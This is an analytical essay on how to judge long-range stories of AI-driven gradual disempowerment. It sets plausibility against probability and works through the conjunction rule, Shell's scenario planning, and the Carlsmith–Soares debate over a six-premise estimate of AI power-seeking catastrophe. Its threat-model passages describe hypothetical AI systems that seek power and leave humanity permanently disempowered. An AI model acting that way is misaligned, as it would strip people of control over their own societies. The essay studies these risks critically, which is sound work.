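# Plausibility and probability in long-range stories of AI-driven decline

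## Stories of slow AI-driven decline and what is asked of them

A long-range story of AI-driven decline describes how people might lose income, influence and control to artificial intelligence (AI) over years or decades, in steps that each look manageable. Academics, investment analysts and government departments have published such stories since the start of 2025. Some give dates and figures. Many include no statement of how likely the events are, so readers have to judge that from how the story is told.

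Older warnings about AI mostly describe a sudden takeover by AI systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes these from newer accounts, in which smaller disruptions accumulate and no takeover need occur. The central hypothesis of the newer accounts is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps, as AI replaces them in each area.

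### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. An employer has to offer wages that somebody will accept. A government that relies on income tax collects more when its citizens earn more, and it needs officials and soldiers who will carry out its orders. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has yet been without it.

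In this argument, AI systems become cheaper or better than people at a growing range of tasks, and firms that use them outcompete firms that don't. Wages shrink as a share of national income, and people make fewer of the decisions about what the economy produces. The state can then raise its revenue from automated business instead of from workers, and can automate its own offices and police, so it loses a practical reason to keep its citizens prosperous and content. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live off oil or minerals and so depend less on their citizens' consent. Culture also comes to depend less on people. Until now, ideas have needed people to invent them and pass them on, but they need people less as AI systems write, recommend and keep people company.

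People may well still vote and shop at the end of this chain, but doing so has less influence than it used to, because the other source of pressure, the need for people, is gone.

The three systems also affect one another. Owners of automated businesses can spend their profits on lobbying, and the laws they obtain can raise their profits further. They can also pay for persuasion, and a public that has grown used to leaving decisions to AI will ask less of its legislators. This feedback matters because people usually correct problems in one system by applying pressure from another, as when voters get legislators to regulate firms or a change in attitudes brings down a government. If people are losing influence over all three at about the same time, they may have no working system left with which to repair the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process could become effectively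 irreversible, and that in the worst case people would be unable to secure even their own subsistence.

The thesis assumes rather little at the start. It requires no single transformative advance, and no AI system has to plot against anyone or disobey its owner. The later stages require a stronger assumption, that the drift continues for a long time without effective resistance. Critics have attacked this part. Jedlička, for example, objects that the feedback in the account always makes things worse.

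### What a scenario is for

Kulveit and colleagues offer a general argument. Other writers put similar material into a scenario narrative, a step-by-step story of one way the future could unfold. The word "scenario" comes from the theatre by way of Hollywood. Spaniol and Rowland recount in *Defining scenario* (2019) that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it to Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the American military. Kahn reportedly liked the word because it emphasized making up a story more than forecasting.

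That emphasis has lasted. Spaniol and Rowland collected 405 passages in which planners described what a scenario is, kept the 77 that amounted to definitions, and counted the words. "Future" appeared 85 times, "possible" 26 and "plausible" 19. "Probable" was not among the most frequent terms. The count partly reflects their sources, which came mainly from the intuitive logics school of scenario planning. Planners in this school, which was developed largely at the oil company Shell, build several plausible stories and give none of them a probability. Other schools work with probable or preferred futures. Under Spaniol and Rowland's composite definition, scenarios also come in sets, each meaningfully different from the rest. By that standard, many famous AI stories are only part of a scenario exercise.

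A scenario can predict, explore or recommend, and what it has to get right depends on which of these its author wants it to do. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how a particular target can be reached. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, match these questions to predictive, explorative and normative ways of thinking.

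Readers can judge a prediction by what happened and, if its author has made enough predictions, by how often that author has been right. AI 2027, a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, is mainly a prediction. Its authors called it their "best guess" in the summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site.

Exploratory scenarios should be judged by how useful they are. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five stories, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to a runaway acceleration. For the original 2023 set, the office's staff took five large uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, narrowed the list to 13, and had experts vote for the five that were most diverse and informative. They did not select for likelihood, and the updated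 edition explicitly puts likelihoods out of scope. Civil servants are meant to test a policy against all five stories to find where it would fail. The exercise may still be useful if none of the five comes about. It would fail if the stories were incoherent, too similar, or left out the kind of future that then arrived.

A recommendation has to pass a different test, which is whether people could carry out the plan and whether it would achieve their goals. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, describes governments delaying superintelligence until 2040, and its authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". If governments ignore the plan, the story will turn out false, but that will be only weak evidence about whether the plan was good.

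One document often serves two of these purposes, and readers don't always treat it as the kind of document it claims to be. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* opens by calling itself "a scenario, not a prediction", yet Fortune (2026) reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities answered it with current economic data, much as one would answer a forecast. Warnings are particularly hard to separate from predictions. An author who describes a decline in order to prevent it is in a sense predicting what will happen if nobody listens, and succeeds if the decline doesn't happen. The Government Office for Science handles this by writing its stories as though the British government did nothing in response, so that officials can add their own policies and compare the results. Most published stories are less clear about whose reactions they have left out.

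### Plausible and probable

Plausibility is a judgement, made without a number, that a story is coherent and could happen. Probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is, and anyone who uses it has to follow the rules of the probability calculus.

Scenario researchers treat plausibility as a requirement but disagree about what it means and how to apply it, as Urueña (2019) notes in *Understanding "plausibility"*. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) calls a scenario plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". Others look for consistency with past events, which would be a problem for anyone writing about advanced AI, because much of what such stories describe has no close precedent. People outside the field may not distinguish plausibility from probability at all. When Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario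 Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked some participants for extreme but "plausible" outcomes and others for extreme but "probable" ones, the two groups gave much the same values.

Scholars also switch between plausibility and probability. Jedlička writes that the gradual accounts neglect social conflict and that this limits their plausibility, but elsewhere that their probability of coming true "appears limited". These are separate criticisms, because many different stories can each be thoroughly plausible and still have only one chance in a thousand of happening.

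Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, explain why the rules of probability apply even to a future that will occur only once, when there are no past cases in which to count how often AI displaced a civilisation's workers. The rules constrain how one person's numbers fit together. Somebody who thinks an event is 70% likely has to think its absence is 30% likely, whatever the event. Outside games of chance, the rules seldom determine which number to give, and two people who know different things may reasonably give different ones.

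One of these constraints, the conjunction rule, bears directly on stories. Under this rule, two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. Judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

Your neighbour cannot be more likely to catch flu from the children and miss work on Monday than to miss work on Monday for any reason. The second possibility includes the first, along with absences caused by a strike, a broken boiler or a hangover. The flu version may still sound more natural, because it is easier to picture and gives a reason. A story of AI-driven decline also combines several events, but many more of them.

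### A risk without an event

The neighbour either turns up on Monday or doesn't. Much of the difficulty with slow decline is that nothing so definite marks its arrival.

Forecasters who want their work to be checkable name a condition and a deadline. The Citrini scenario has both, since it puts American unemployment at 10.2% in June 2028, and anyone will be able to check that. Gradual disempowerment has no such date, because human influence over a government or an economy is a matter of degree and can shrink for decades without ending on a particular day.

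The British Crown is an example of a slow loss of power that is hard to date. Monarchs once governed and now do not, though they still formally assent to every law. One could date the loss to 1708, when a monarch last refused to approve a bill, or to 1834, when a monarch last dismissed a government. Both dates are defensible, though they are 126 years apart. The choice depends on which power one counts, and the surviving ceremony of assent does not help settle it.

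Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment along this continuum. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence falls, though they may live better than before. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably meet their own needs. These outcomes are so different that anyone asked for "the probability of gradual disempowerment" would have to know which was meant. If AI makes the economy as a whole richer while people become unable to feed themselves from it, those people have also lost their share. By the conjunction rule, then, absolute disempowerment cannot be more probable than relative disempowerment in such a world, but the rule doesn't determine how much less probable it is. Kulveit and colleagues also list among the open problems how to measure human influence and how much of it people would have to lose to count as disempowered.

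Some similar accounts do end in an event. In the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's version, as Jedlička summarises it, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate and converge until society collapses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control in similar terms, with small disruptions wearing down resilience until some critical event sets off a catastrophe, though it adds that no single agent or "single defining event" causes the whole. A collapse would be noticeable, so one could in principle attach a probability and a deadline to it without knowing what would trigger it. The thesis of Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require a collapse. People could go on losing influence indefinitely, and two observers of the same society could disagree about whether the outcome it describes had happened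 yet.

A story of slow decline is attractive because it can show the decline building up by degrees, which a single number cannot, and can explain why people who might have objected at each step did not. It also leaves readers with little else to go on when they decide how worried to be.

One question is whether detail misleads readers. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is valuable to work events out in detail and offer specific hypotheses, even when a particular one is unlikely. Authors may keep in mind that a detailed story is less likely to be true. Do readers, or does a well-made story of decline leave them thinking decline is more likely than they have reason to believe?

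The other question is whether scenarios should include probabilities. Scenario planners have tended to choose between plausibility and probability as if one ruled out the other. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, want them to drop this habit. Readers would learn from a probability how seriously the author means the story, but the number might also give false precision to something that nobody has yet defined well enough to count.

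## What the rules of probability say about added detail

Under the conjunction rule, adding an event to a story can never make the whole story more probable. The chain rule multiplies the story's probability by the probability of the new event given the earlier ones, so the story loses less probability when the earlier events make the new one more likely.

### The chain rule

Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. To find the probability of B given A, one takes the probability that both happen and divides it by the probability of A:

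P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). To add C, one treats "A and B" as a single event and repeats the step:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

None of these factors can be greater than 1, so each new event either lowers the product or leaves it unchanged.

A short story of slow decline, loosely based on the thesis of Kulveit and colleagues, might have three links: wages fall below a quarter of national income (A), governments come to raise most of their revenue from automated businesses (B), and legislators stop responding to what voters want (C). Suppose someone gives each a probability of 0.4 of happening by 2060. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for real ones.

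If the links are independent, so that none makes another more or less likely, the story's probability is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. But independence would be surprising here, because in the thesis each loss helps bring about the next. If B has a probability of 0.7 given A, and C has a probability of 0.8 given both, the story's probability is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224, three and a half times as high.

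The overall probabilities of B and C can still be 0.4. If automated revenue has a probability of 0.7 when wages collapse and 0.2 when they don't, its overall probability is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. The overall probability that voters lose their influence is also 0.4, of which 0.224 comes from this story and 0.176 from other ways it could happen. The ending is therefore much more probable than the story.

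Treating connected events as independent can do harm. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* recounts the trial of Sally Clark, an Englishwoman whose two babies had died. A paediatrician testified that about one baby in 8,500 dies unexpectedly in families like the Clarks, and multiplied that figure by itself to get one chance in about 73 million of two such deaths. The multiplication is valid only if one death leaves the risk of another unchanged, but siblings share genes and a home, so their risks may be connected. The court convicted Clark in 1999, and she spent three years in prison before her conviction was overturned in 2003.

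### Details the conclusion needs

Suppose the story also says that Portugal is the first country to abolish income tax, and that this has a probability of 0.05 if everything else in the story happens. The probability of the full story drops to 0.224 × 0.05, or about 0.011, while the probability of the claim about wages, revenue and voters stays at 0.224. If Portugal keeps its income tax, the author will have got that detail wrong, but nobody will have a reason to worry less about the broader claim.

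A detail is illustrative if the ending is just as likely without it, and essential if the ending can't happen without it. Many details are a mixture of the two, because a specific case stands in for a general one. It doesn't matter whether Portugal is the first country to manage without taxing wages, but some government has to. A fair critic replaces the specific detail with the broadest version that would still support the conclusion, and asks how probable that is. For example, the exact unemployment rate in the Citrini scenario was always very unlikely, but the story requires only a rate high enough to do serious damage.

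If authors defend a detail as a mere illustration when somebody calls it improbable, they can't also use it as a reason to believe the ending.

### Many improbable stories with one ending

Suppose that each year people either lose some influence or regain the same amount, and that each year has a 60% chance of being a losing year, whatever happened before. Over ten years there are 1,024 possible histories. In the most likely one, people lose influence every year. Its probability is 0.6 to the tenth power, which is about 0.006, or one chance in 165.

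People end the decade with less influence than they had at the start if at least six of the ten years are losing years, which happens in 386 of the histories. Only one history can occur, so the probability of a decline is the sum of the probabilities of those 386, which is 0.63. A decline is therefore more likely than not, although each particular story of decline is very unlikely.

An author can therefore truthfully call a history the most likely one and say that it almost certainly won't happen. That history is also unusual among histories of decline, because the most likely number of losing years is six and a typical decline includes several years in which things get better. A reader who expects an unbroken decline may take the first good year as a sign that the decline is over. The single most likely outcome, or mode, can mislead about dates in the same way, and the year in AI 2027's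 title was a mode rather than a median.

Refuting one story should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely the ending is. If somebody proved the unbroken decline impossible, the probability of decline in this example would still round to 0.63.

### When the product comes out too low

People who know that long stories are improbable can make the opposite mistake and divide an argument into so many steps that its conclusion looks less likely than it is. Much of the debate about this mistake concerns an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the probability that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070 and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the previous ones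 were true.

| Premise | Probability given the premises above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
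| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that did not fit all six premises. He called the numbers unstable. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. A later deadline would raise the total, though the main argument would work without a deadline. These figures are not estimates of gradual disempowerment, because Carlsmith left out catastrophes that do not centre on AI systems seeking power.

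In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That statement has no deadline or list of premises, so it is not a straightforward revision of his earlier 5% estimate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had criticized this kind of estimate before the report appeared, using a forecast about Donald Trump as his example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. Yudkowsky wrote *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* when Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction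 markets put it at 74%.

Yudkowsky thought that Silver had probably estimated Trump's chances in the later stages from his position in August 2015, when he should have assumed that Trump had already won several contests. Other people who multiply stages overlook routes that skip a stage. They also tend to avoid probabilities close to 1, so anyone can push the total towards zero by adding stages. Yudkowsky at first called the mistake the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The reference entry *multiple stage fallacy* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, warns that the mistake may be more persuasive to readers who have heard of the conjunction fallacy.

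Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls in between. Soares's own estimate was 77% with three steps and 69% with six, and he took the difference as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

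Soares also argued that if the early steps in a chain do happen, some underlying force is probably behind all of them. For example, a country might have a 50% chance of having fragile institutions. If they are fragile, the links about wages, revenue and voters each have a probability of 0.7, and if they are robust, 0.1. Each link then has an overall probability of 0.4, as in the first example, and no link causes another. But the probability that all three happen is 0.172, instead of the 0.064 that independence would give. If the wage and revenue links both happen, the institutions are almost certainly fragile, and the probability of the last link rises from 0.4 to about 0.69.

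Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many things to be true, such as an argument that lightning will strike you while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Squeezing an argument into fewer premises can hide how much it assumes, and if one factor lies behind several steps, a good formulation makes that factor a premise. He had also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps did not determine his answer, because he admitted that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six. He was, however, considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may well be one in which it goes on to take over.

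The programmer Jeff Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) after Yudkowsky called his estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death to revive them later, would work a "ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman said he had used conditional probabilities all along. He agreed that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row and then reason from that position. But he argued that two examples could not show that the method usually fails, and that businesses use it successfully to estimate how many people will complete each step towards buying something. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled in a comment quoted under Yudkowsky's post that the top forecasters used the method all the time.

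The chain rule is exact, so if a product is too low, either at least one factor is too low or the conclusion can be true without all the steps. Small errors compound. If six steps should each be assigned 0.9, the product is 0.53, but a cautious forecaster who assigns 0.8 to each gets 0.26. When the steps are unlikely, the same caution makes the answer too high. If three steps should each be assigned 0.1, the product is 0.001, but assigning 0.3 to each gives 0.027. The multiple-stage fallacy is therefore a reason to raise an estimate only if the separate steps should be assigned higher probabilities or the conclusion can be true without all of them.

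Most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from disagreement about the probabilities of the individual steps, not from multiplying them. In the three-step version, Soares gave 95% to the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems, and Carlsmith gave it 35%.

### Whether slow decline has many routes

Soares wanted forecasters to check which side of an argument has to satisfy several conditions at once. He sketched a case in which humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture is competent. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% yields a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions are met.

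One can argue similarly that slow decline is disjunctive, meaning that any one of many routes to it is enough. The rule for two routes is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), where the subtraction prevents counting the overlap twice. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, uses the simple case with no overlap. It estimates that if developers build artificial general intelligence by 2070, the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control is about 6% and the chance of other catastrophes related to such AI is another 6%, for a total of about 12%.

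Extra routes to an outcome add less to its total probability when they depend on the same things. Five independent routes with a probability of 0.1 each give a 41% chance that at least one leads to the outcome. If all five occur in exactly the same circumstances, the chance is still 10%. The routes to gradual disempowerment share a major condition, since all of them need AI to become cheaper or better than people at a wide range of work.

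Each route also has to be enough to cause the outcome by itself. In the thesis of Kulveit and colleagues it often isn't, because the worst outcome requires people to lose influence over the economy, the state and culture together. If there were three independent ways of losing each system, each with a probability of 0.3, and any one of the nine were enough, disempowerment would be 96% likely. It would be 28% likely if people had to lose all three systems and the losses were independent. Feedback between the systems would raise that figure, but never above 66%, the chance of losing any given system through at least one of its three routes.

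Every route also depends on nobody blocking it, and a single law or political movement could block several at once. If there is a 60% chance of a response that closes all five routes in the earlier example, the total falls from 41% to 16%. Jedlička complains that the feedback in these accounts only ever makes things worse. That complaint is important because a list of routes to decline that leaves out the forces against it will give too high a total, even if the probabilities are combined correctly.

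It is hard to know how strong those forces would be. Soares expected little from them. He called the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning and bet that governments would not even stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. But Carlsmith pointed to the reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. A slow decline would bring fewer such shocks but give people longer to react. If there were a 10% chance of a lasting reversal in every five-year period, the decline would have a 35% chance of continuing for fifty years. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that the chance of a reversal shrinks as people lose the means to bring one about. Much depends on whether people notice what they are losing while they can still act.

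### When a mechanism should change a reader's mind

Adding a mechanism to a story can't make the story more probable, but learning about a mechanism can make the ending more probable.

Suppose a reader has never considered that governments might look after their citizens partly because they need the tax. She gives a probability of 0.2 to the idea that governments stop serving workers once they no longer need workers' taxes. She thinks voters have a 0.5 chance of losing their influence if the idea is right and a 0.05 chance if it is wrong, so her overall probability for that loss is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. Then she reads about rentier states, finds the evidence good, and raises her probability for the idea to 0.6, which raises her probability for the loss to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. This breaks no rule of probability, and her probability that the idea is right and voters lose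 their influence is 0.3, still less than her overall probability for the loss.

She would be wrong to raise her estimate that much just because she had heard a good story. A skilled author can invent a convincing mechanism for almost any ending. Suppose such an author would produce a convincing account 90% of the time if the mechanism were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. Reading one should then raise her probability for the mechanism from 0.2 to about 0.27, and her probability for the loss of influence from 0.14 to about 0.17. If she had already allowed for the mechanism, a new story about it should not change her estimates.

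Because rentier states are real, they are better evidence than an invented scene. But Norway also earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, so a reader who raises her estimate after learning about the rentier states should lower it somewhat after learning about Norway.

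## Why the intuitive-logics school refuses to assign probabilities

Intuitive-logics planners give several reasons for leaving probabilities out of their scenarios. Some are stronger than others, and some support a narrower rule than the one the planners follow.

### How the practice began at Shell

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a system that planned the company's work from oil well to petrol station six years ahead. Many of Shell's commitments ran for longer than that, and the system got a lot wrong even within its six years, as Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) recount in *Living in the Futures*. Shell dropped it in the early 1970s. By then Ted Newland, whom Shell had assigned to think about the future, was writing alternative futures with a few colleagues. Pierre Wack, who had run planning at Shell's French subsidiary, joined them around 1971. Newland and Wack insisted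 above all that a story be plausible. They did not attach likelihoods to their stories, as American scenario planners tended to, or concentrate on what ought to happen, as French ones did.

Wack's earliest scenarios, for France, combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, wrote that the four combinations gave decision-makers little help because they only spelled out obvious uncertainties. He found it more useful to look for predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences are still to come. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, people downstream in Benares can know that the water will reach them in about a week.

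Shell's planners came to think of an oil shortage in the same way. Demand was growing fast, and some of the countries with the most oil left, such as Saudi Arabia, would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep increasing production. In September 1972 the planners showed top management one family of scenarios in which supply fell short and prices rose steeply, and another in which the world somehow found enough oil. The managers were interested, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the scenarios. Wack concluded that he had to change how managers pictured the world, and that a good document was not enough to do it. The 1973 scenarios had more influence, partly because of an oil embargo that October.

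Wilkinson and Kupers, both former Shell employees, found no solid example of the company foreseeing events better than its competitors, despite the legend that it predicted the 1973 oil crisis. Kees van der Heijden, who took over the scenario team in 1988, wanted long interviews with Shell's leaders so that the stories would deal with what worried them.

### From a question to four stories

The version of the method that most organisations now use comes from Global Business Network, a consultancy founded by former Shell planners. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes’ A Treatise on Probability*, work through it using an imaginary company that supplies rare-earth metals for electric-car batteries.

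The company starts with a focal question, here what it will be worth in five years. Participants list the driving forces, which are anything that could affect the answer, such as electricity prices or the spread of charging points. They group the forces that affect one another and trace each group to an outcome, such as the number of electric cars sold. For the most important groups, they choose two extreme but plausible outcomes, say 20 million cars and 100 million. They then keep the two groups with the most uncertain outcomes, called the critical uncertainties. Here these are car sales and the Bank of England's interest rate, which could be anywhere from −2% to 15%. The two extremes of each form a grid with four corners, and participants write a story for each corner that explains who does what, in what order and why.

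Managers then test their plans against each story. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, advise them to treat each story in turn as certain. Noah, for example, built an ark because God had told him the flood was coming, and might never have thought of one if he had considered a flood a remote possibility. Once managers have listed their options, they can look for ones that would work tolerably in every story, or that they could change cheaply if one story started to come true.

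### Whether a planner needs a complete list of futures

The probabilities of rival outcomes must add up to 1, so anyone who assigns them needs a complete list of outcomes, only one of which can happen. According to Derbyshire and colleagues, Shell avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because nobody can write such a list for a distant future that will contain things no one has yet imagined.

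The four stories about the mining company don't cover every possible future. Sales of 60 million cars with interest rates at 5% would fit none of them, though that combination may be more likely than any of the four corners of the grid. The planners could divide the grid into quarters, so that every combination within their chosen extremes fell into one, and give each quarter a probability. But each quarter includes mild futures as well as the extreme one at its corner, and the story describes only the extreme one. A reader who saw "25%" above the story would probably misunderstand what the number referred to.

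The English economist G. L. S. Shackle gave the fullest theoretical defence of this position, mostly before Shell had produced any scenarios. He and Shell's planners only later discovered how much they agreed. Jefferson's *The Passage of Time* (2014) reproduces an April 1981 letter in which Shackle describes his excitement at reading a lecture about Shell's approach. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* sets out two of Shackle's arguments against probability.

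One reason concerns what Shackle called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances in which people make them. A gambler can toss a coin a thousand times and count the heads, but an oil company that decides to cut its refining capacity cannot repeat the decision under the same conditions and count the outcomes. This is a good objection to probabilities based on frequencies. It doesn't apply to probabilities that express how strongly a person believes something, and Derbyshire accepts that Shackle needs a further argument against those.

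Shackle argued that a new hypothesis gives nobody a reason to think the old ones less possible, yet their probabilities have to fall to make room for it. Suppose you have lost your keys and give a 60% chance to the coat and 40% to the kitchen. Then you remember that you visited your sister yesterday. If you give her house 20%, the others might fall to 48% and 32%, although you have learned nothing new about the coat or the kitchen.

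Shackle was right that the keys could be in the coat just as easily as before. But you should be less confident of finding them there, and the lower number reflects that. You could also have kept 10% for "somewhere else" from the beginning. Shackle replied that doing so only concedes that the list is incomplete, and that the numbers will still have to change when you think of a specific place. Both points are true, but people revise their probabilities whenever they learn something, and needing to revise them is no reason not to assign them.

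One can also get a complete list simply by asking about one outcome at a time. American unemployment will either be above 10% in June 2028 or it won't, and every future, including those nobody has imagined, falls into one of those two groups. The need for a complete list therefore doesn't justify refusing to give a probability for a clearly defined outcome in one of the stories, though it is a good reason not to divide 100% among a handful of them.

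The probability might still rest on very little evidence. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the chance of a European war, or the price of copper twenty years ahead. Derbyshire and colleagues take from Keynes the idea of evidential weight, the amount of evidence behind a judgement, and illustrate it with a woman who is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match well and expects a close contest. She has never heard of either player in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which. She may give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, yet many people would bet only on the first.

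The example shows that a probability alone can leave out something important, but not that it is useless. She could say "50%, and I know nothing about them", and add that in the third match a single fact would move her estimate close to 0 or 100%. Derbyshire and colleagues would use evidential weight to rank the driving forces by uncertainty, a step for which they think the scenario literature offers little guidance. A planner could report that weight alongside a probability.

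### The pull of the likeliest story

Michael Jefferson, once Shell's chief economist, gave a more practical reason, according to Derbyshire. When scenarios were assigned probabilities, people focused on the numbers and lost interest in working through unlikely futures, including those that could seriously harm the company.

This is believable, and it comes from an eyewitness. But without stated probabilities, Shell's managers still guessed at them, apparently from the way the scenarios were arranged. By the mid-1970s the company commonly produced three scenarios at a time, and Wilkinson and Kupers report that managers were tempted to take the middle one as the best guess. From 1989 the planners usually wrote two.

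People can also dismiss a future that sounds unlikely even when nobody has given it a probability. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by González and Heracleous of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a planning team wrote scenarios in 2005 that included a growing role for private companies. Many of the centre's leaders considered commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the team's scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the old assumptions. In 2020 a private company began flying NASA's astronauts. The team's scenarios did have some influence, since the centre gradually took up the idea of linking NASA with commercial partners, but leaving out probabilities did not get them a hearing.

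Jefferson's reason is strongest in a workshop, where a facilitator can make everyone spend an afternoon considering a future they don't believe in. The reader of a published story about AI has no facilitator and often no second story to compare it with. Without a stated probability, that reader may assume the author expects the story to come true.

### Changing how managers see the present

After 1972 Wack cared less about whether a scenario came true than about whether it made managers question their assumptions. Van der Heijden, quoted in WikiEducator's *A brief history*, similarly said that forecasting produces answers, while scenario planning had made people "ask the crucial questions". On this view, a scenario is more an exercise than a prediction, so it makes little sense to ask how probable it is.

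Wack also thought forecasts tended to fail when they mattered most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was 2.1% growth in 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8%. But this is a criticism of forecasts that give a single figure. A forecaster who had given a recession a one-in-four chance would have warned people about it without predicting it.

In Wack's own account, probabilities helped change managers' minds. One of the 1972 scenarios assumed that oil supply would keep up with demand. The planners nicknamed it "three miracles" because it required three very unlikely things: huge discoveries, producing countries willing to drain their reserves for money they couldn't use, and no war, accident or surge in demand that would call for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each producing region, and thought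 success in all of them very unlikely. If there were four regions and their results were independent, the chance would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. The true figure could be higher, since a new drilling technique might help everywhere at once, but success in every region would still be unlikely. The planners were applying the conjunction rule to the story their managers believed, and Wack thought this made managers see how disruptive the coming change would be.

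The planners also judged how likely the other scenarios were. Wack called the family with the oil shortage the "most likely outcome", and by 1973 he thought a steep price rise was certain and was unsure only of its date and size. So the school's most famous success included a confident forecast. The uncertainty the planners didn't quantify was mainly about timing, scale and how governments would respond.

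Shell's planners had no objection to numbers in general. Wack disliked computer models, but his colleagues used them to check that a story was consistent, such as whether its oil price fitted its rate of economic growth. Wilkinson and Kupers call quantification essential to scenarios. A figure inside a story, such as the unemployment rate in the Citrini scenario, describes how bad things would get if the story happened, but readers can easily mistake its precision for confidence that the story will happen.

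Judging scenarios by their effect on people has another difficulty. Newland said that the job was to "manipulate people into being open-minded". An author who keeps rewriting a story until it changes minds will end up with a persuasive story, whether or not the events it describes are likely. This may be harmless in a company whose managers need to question their assumptions, but it gives readers little reason to treat the story's persuasiveness as evidence that those events will happen.

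### Rival accounts of plausibility

Planners who don't use probability have to use plausibility for some of the same purposes, but they don't agree on what plausibility is. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios*, notes that people widely assume scenarios must be plausible to be effective, though little is known about plausibility.

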